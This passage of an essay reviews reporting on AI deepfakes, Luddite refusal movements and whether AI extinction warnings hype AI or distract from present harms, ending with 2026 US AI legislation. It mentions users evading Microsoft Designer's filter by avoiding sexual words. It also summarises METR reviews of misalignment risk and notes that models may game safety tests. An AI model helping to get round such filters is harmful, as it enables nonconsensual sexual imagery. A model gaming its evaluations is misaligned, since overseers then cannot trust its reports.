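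Nine days later Rose wrote about fake pornographic images of Swift herself in *Taylor Swift Is Living Every Woman's AI Porn Nightmare*. The images drew millions of views on Twitter, according to 404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet*, and the White House said it was "alarmed". Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* put much of the blame on Elon Musk, who had dismantled the site's trust and safety teams. The toolmakers also played a part. People could make such images with Microsoft's Designer, and the Columbia Journalism Review explained that users could get around its filter by describing positions and objects instead of using sexual words. Rose and Pearson had described much the same trick in October.

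In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to distribute sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them. This gave victims one of the things Goldberg had asked for, but the law does little about the companies that build the tools. Bloomberg Government's commentary *Paris Hilton Is the Legal Voice We Need for Deepfake Concerns* supports the act and a further bill that would let victims sue. It praises both for putting liability on the people who make or possess deepfakes without requiring platforms to run costly detection programs. Rose had objected to that kind of arrangement. Before the act became law, Indicator, a publication about online deception, also complained that the bill "doesn't go after the core problem".

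Rose returned to deepfakes in 2026 and found that they can upset people without being pornographic. 404 Media's *K-pop Fans Are Calling Out Creepy Deepfakes of Idols* describes fans of Korean pop music who make videos of themselves kissing and cuddling their favorite singers. In one, Keonho of the group CORTIS, who is a minor, gives a fan a hug and a kiss on the cheek. A law against sexually explicit images wouldn't cover that video. Other fans tried to protect the singers by reporting and shaming the people who made these videos, and Rose concluded that shame was "one of the only effective deterrents" where technical and legal safeguards were missing. She gives no figures to show that shame deters anyone, and there was some legal pressure, since a label representing the singer Jennie had promised civil and criminal action against people who violated her rights.

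### Refusal and organizing offline

*You Can't Post Your Way Out of Fascism* barely mentions AI, but it is the best guide to what Rose thinks people should do about powerful technology companies. Drawing on the sociologist Katherine Cross, Rose calls posting "an individualist solution to problems that can only be solved by collective action". Outrage on social media, she argues, feels like politics and keeps people scrolling. She admires neighbors who watched for immigration raids in New York and others who handed out food after the Los Angeles wildfires. Some of them coordinated through Discord and messaging apps, which she doesn't mind because the groups grew out of existing relationships.

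Two of Rose's later articles are about artists who try to make people notice their dependence on AI. 404 Media's *'Slop Evader' Lets You Surf the Web Like It's 2022* describes a browser extension by Tega Brain that hides everything published since ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. "Slop" is a common word for low-quality AI content. The extension searched seven sites, including YouTube and Reddit, but couldn't find any recent news. Rose saw that limitation as part of the extension's purpose. In passages that Slashdot quoted, she says Brain wants people to ask how they can collectively refuse an internet full of synthetic media, and that any such refusal "will need to be a group effort".

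Sam Lavigne's Slow LLM, the subject of 404 Media's *This Web Tool Sabotages AI Chatbots By Making Them Really, Really Slow*, is more of a prank. A chatbot's web page uses a standard browser function, Fetch, to collect each answer. Slow LLM replaces that function with one that releases the answer very slowly, so the chatbot seems to be struggling. Lavigne worries about "de-skilling", in which people forget how to do things they have handed to a machine. He argues that difficulty is part of learning and wants to restore some of it. In Tom's Guide's *Not ready to QuitGPT?*, a reviewer tried the tool and went back to Google for a search.

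Lavigne told Rose that he had used the chatbot Claude to write some of the code for Slow LLM, until the tool began to work and he had to finish without Claude. He also offers a version that slows chatbots for everyone on a home, school or office network, and was thinking about testing it on "unwitting subjects". Rose treats this as mischief, but it is an odd way to make people reflect on their habits, because someone who thinks ChatGPT has broken down learns nothing about depending on it.

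By July 2026 Rose had found something closer to a movement. 404 Media's *Being a Luddite Is Fun Again* reports on the "Summer of Ludd", a week of free events in New York that the organizers advertised without social media. The name refers to the Luddites, 19th-century English workers who smashed factory machines. Participants held a phone-free rave and taught people to flirt without apps. About a hundred people marched through Manhattan in gnome hats and held a mock trial of Sam Altman. Witnesses accused OpenAI of taking artists' work, causing "AI psychosis" and worsening climate change. The crowd found Altman guilty and stamped on a giant cardboard phone.

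Rose says these Luddites want to build other ways of meeting and organizing so that people no longer need the big platforms, but they don't want to abandon technology entirely. Their events are meant to show that this is possible by letting people enjoy it. Interest extends beyond New York, and Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026) reports that Luddite clubs are spreading on college campuses.

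### Can refusal restrain a large company?

An obvious objection is that Microsoft and OpenAI will hardly notice if a few people stop using their products. Rose sees at least part of this problem. She asks how the Luddites can reach a mass audience while avoiding the usual channels, and how they can stop companies from turning their cause into a fashion. She had just photographed a subway advertisement for used electronics with the slogan "AB > AI", posted it online almost by reflex, and woken to thousands of reactions. The Luddites also found it hard to leave the platforms. A reporter for The Free Press had to register online for their conference and saw people in the lobby looking at their phones.

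Rose's partial answer is that refusal can work if enough people do it together. Brain hopes that public distaste will push search engines to filter out synthetic content, and DuckDuckGo had already added a way to hide AI images. Bucky, one of the Luddite organizers, argues that crowds filled Cairo's Tahrir Square during the Arab Spring because a million people lived nearby, although Twitter claimed credit. Rose adds that such gatherings show that the future technology companies call inevitable "is perhaps not so inevitable". People who believe they have no choice about AI won't organize to change it, so showing them otherwise has some value.

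The response Rose favours is weaker against the harms she reported at Motherboard. Someone who worries about losing the ability to write can stop using a chatbot. The children in LAION-5B and the women in fake nudes never chose to use an image generator, and they gain nothing by refusing to use one. They need companies to check their data and governments to require it, as Luccioni and Goldberg told Rose. In her later articles, Rose doesn't reject that kind of regulation, but she doesn't explain how a week of events in a park would bring it about.

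*You Can't Post Your Way Out of Fascism* contains a better model, which Rose takes from her opponents. Moms for Liberty, a right-wing group that campaigns to remove books from schools, won power "one public school board and small town at a time". Its members organized in person, as the Luddites do, but to win control of institutions that make rules. Rose presents the group as an example to the left in general, and hasn't described an equivalent campaign on AI.

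## Do extinction warnings exaggerate AI and distract from present harms?

The critics Rose sided with in 2023 made two complaints about extinction warnings. The hype claim is that the warnings make AI seem more capable than it is, which benefits its makers. The distraction claim is that they take attention away from harm AI is doing now. AI's progress since 2023 has badly weakened the hype claim. The distraction claim is harder to test, but it looks wrong about the public and more plausible about Congress.

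### Was AI overrated?

People in 2023 could overrate GPT-4 or what would come after it. Bender and Gebru objected mainly to people describing existing programs as powerful minds, and they had a point about GPT-4. In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 completed some that every public model METR had tested had failed, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. GPT-4 was far weaker, so anyone who thought it was about to escape human control was overrating it.

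But the pause letter was about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the extinction statement didn't name any model. Both were warnings about the future, so the fair way to judge them is by what happened next.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders, whom critics most often accuse of hype, were only slightly too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to arrive within six to 18 months.

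Todd was also wrong, despite being more bullish than most. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Most forecasters thought that by the end of the year AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a person three hours, but it reached that level in April.

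The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

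Todd's review starts in 2025, so it doesn't cover claims made in 2023. Mathematics and programming also suit AI unusually well, because a computer can often check the answer. As Todd and most other forecasters expected, AI has not yet had a large effect on economic output or employment. In late 2026, one can still argue that AI's economic importance is overrated, but it is no longer reasonable to say the same of its mathematical ability.

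Some of the people accused of hype for warning of doom have made predictions precise enough to check. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Their scenario did exaggerate the speed of progress, though by much less than the surveyed researchers had underestimated it in mathematics. It also underestimated how much AI companies would earn, predicting $38 billion a year for the largest one in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

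James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, points out in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, that since the mid-twentieth century researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. That record is a good reason to distrust any particular date, but it gives little reason to expect slow progress now, since most forecasters in recent years have underestimated how fast AI would advance.

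### Do warnings help to sell it?

Even an accurate warning could work as advertising. O'Sullivan argues that a company building "humanity's last invention" can escape the ordinary tests of a business, and that this explains why Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Marcus wants society to work much harder on AI safety, but in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* he calls the warnings "essentially free publicity" for AI companies. He thinks they also helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He suspects this is partly why Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones.

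Neither of them separates warnings about AI from promises about its benefits. An investor who expects to get rich from AGI doesn't need an extinction warning to persuade him. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, more than superforecasters had expected by December. Few of their customers can have bought a coding assistant out of fear rather than for more ordinary reasons. Marcus's account of the White House is more plausible, since governments do pay for technology they think is dangerous, but he infers the officials' reasoning without documenting it.

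### Why a capable AI need not be a deadly one

The hype claim assumes that warnings credit AI with powers it doesn't have, so the claim gets weaker as AI gains those powers. But to cause extinction, an AI would also have to pursue something its makers didn't want, find the means to do enormous damage, and keep people from stopping it. A proof about fluid flow isn't evidence that any of this will happen.

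METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing the wrong goals. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than its safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

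Sceptics of extinction warnings can cite METR's low estimate, but it becomes less reassuring as models grow more capable, because it depends on what they can't yet do. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared much more private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from that July's models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

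Nobody knows how to turn such findings into a probability of extinction. The AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behavior, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the tests. AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) similarly objects that estimates of when AGI will arrive are personal judgments about something unprecedented, unlike the odds of a coin toss. That is right, but the uncertainty doesn't favor a low estimate over a high one.

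### Does doom distract the public?

The distraction claim assumes that attention is limited and that any attention given to extinction is taken from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of Nature, who in June 2023 urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Attention is limited, but worry about extinction might instead displace subjects unrelated to AI, or make people more curious about everything AI does. The effect may also differ between the public, the press, lawmakers and funders.

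The best evidence on distraction is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

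Reading about AI doom made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not make them less worried about immediate harms. They also rated AI as more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase could be due to chance. In the third experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

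One exception came from the second experiment, where people who had read about doom expected immediate harms to matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi asked 4,800 new participants the same question in the third experiment and found no such drop. A real effect of that size would probably have shown up again.

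These experiments also give some support to the claim that extinction warnings exaggerate AI, because people who read about AI catastrophe came away thinking AI was more powerful, at least in its ability to cause one. Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask whether these readers would buy or invest in AI.

The experiments can't show whether extinction warnings distract legislatures or foundations. A survey participant can give two dangers the top score, but committees have limited time and funders have limited money, so attention to one danger can leave less for the other. Five headlines are also far less exposure than months of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators.

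Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They say campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action. If so, even campaigners who care only about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

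### The press and the funders

The effect on news coverage is harder to judge. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines as evidence that alarming coverage of AI often involves existential themes, but this doesn't show that editors dropped other stories to make room. Motherboard kept reporting on present harms after the extinction statement, but it is only one publication and was unusually hostile to the warnings, so its coverage is weak evidence about the press as a whole.

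Loi and colleagues point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had given to AI safety research, according to a 2023 tally. Groups concerned with present harms received much less. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years and Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two. But those grants were larger per year than Ford's 2021 grants to the same two groups, so the spring's warnings had not led Ford to reduce its support for them.

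The funding imbalance is large, but the money spent on AI safety would not necessarily have gone to AI ethics otherwise. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which looks for the most effective charities, many of which fight disease in poor countries. Without the fear of extinction, Open Philanthropy might have spent the money on malaria nets, and not on algorithmic audits.

Loi and colleagues have a better argument about how funders reason. They accept that work on near-term risks and work on long-term risks could in theory inform each other, but say that the longtermist way of counting future generations "is designed to override" concern for the present. That is a strong objection to letting a strict longtermist divide a budget. It is weaker against the many people who, as Brennan noted, expect dangerous AI well before 2100. But even they could decide that a small chance of everyone dying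 outweighs a great many wrongful arrests.

### Does doom distract lawmakers?

O'Sullivan makes his case mostly from policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, labor and discrimination, but by O'Sullivan's account it placed its strongest requirements on companies training very large models. Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. Meanwhile, he argues, the laws protecting warehouse workers from algorithmic management were increasingly inadequate. Loi and colleagues add that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who was later one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. These examples show that people worried about extinction had access to policymakers. To show that their warnings were a distraction, O'Sullivan would also need to identify a worker protection that lawmakers would otherwise have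 passed.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, also argue that the subject has steered policy away from present harms. They note that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament. But they also say that Andreessen and his allies helped move existential risk to the center of American policymaking, which is much the same mistake Rose made in 2023. Their other main example is the California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024. Its supporters talked about catastrophe, but it would have required safety testing and made large companies legally liable for harm. The ethics camp has long wanted companies to be held responsible for what their products do.

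Congress can also act on a present harm while people are warning about extinction, as it did with the Take It Down Act in 2025. The clearest case of the two concerns competing is the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Labor unions and consumer advocates objected. Lawmakers who voted for the audits would also have been voting to suspend state protections.

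Not everyone in the safety camp welcomed this trade either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The two concerns competed because the drafters had tied them together, but Congress could order the audits and leave state laws alone.

Defenders of the warnings reply that the same measures can often serve both concerns. Obernolte's next bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, combines assessments of catastrophic risk with independent audits and the reporting of safety incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An auditor with access to a company's training data could look for both dangerous knowledge and images of child abuse, provided someone asked for both. But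 the bill concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models, so it would probably miss the small apps Rose reported on that turn a classmate's photograph into pornography.

### The quarrel over Amodei's proposals

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his company's support for regulation had already brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. More accusations followed, much like those Altman faced over his licensing plan in 2023.

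Some of the criticism came from people who want regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and called the existing race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he didn't think Amodei should set the pace, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

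On 30 November Amodei published a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. The government could block risky training. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

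In 2023, critics such as Mark Riedl used that phrase to argue that someone other than the companies should write the rules. Opponents of regulation now use it to argue against having the rules. A lawmaker who suspects Amodei's motives could therefore vote either way. The proposals also don't clearly favor Anthropic. A compulsory wait would hold back the leading company, which Karpf thinks is Anthropic, but it could also stop rivals from overtaking it.

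A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October, is better evidence of self-interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes from the safety side but still thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Overriding state laws could free an AI company from obligations, whether or not AI threatens human survival.
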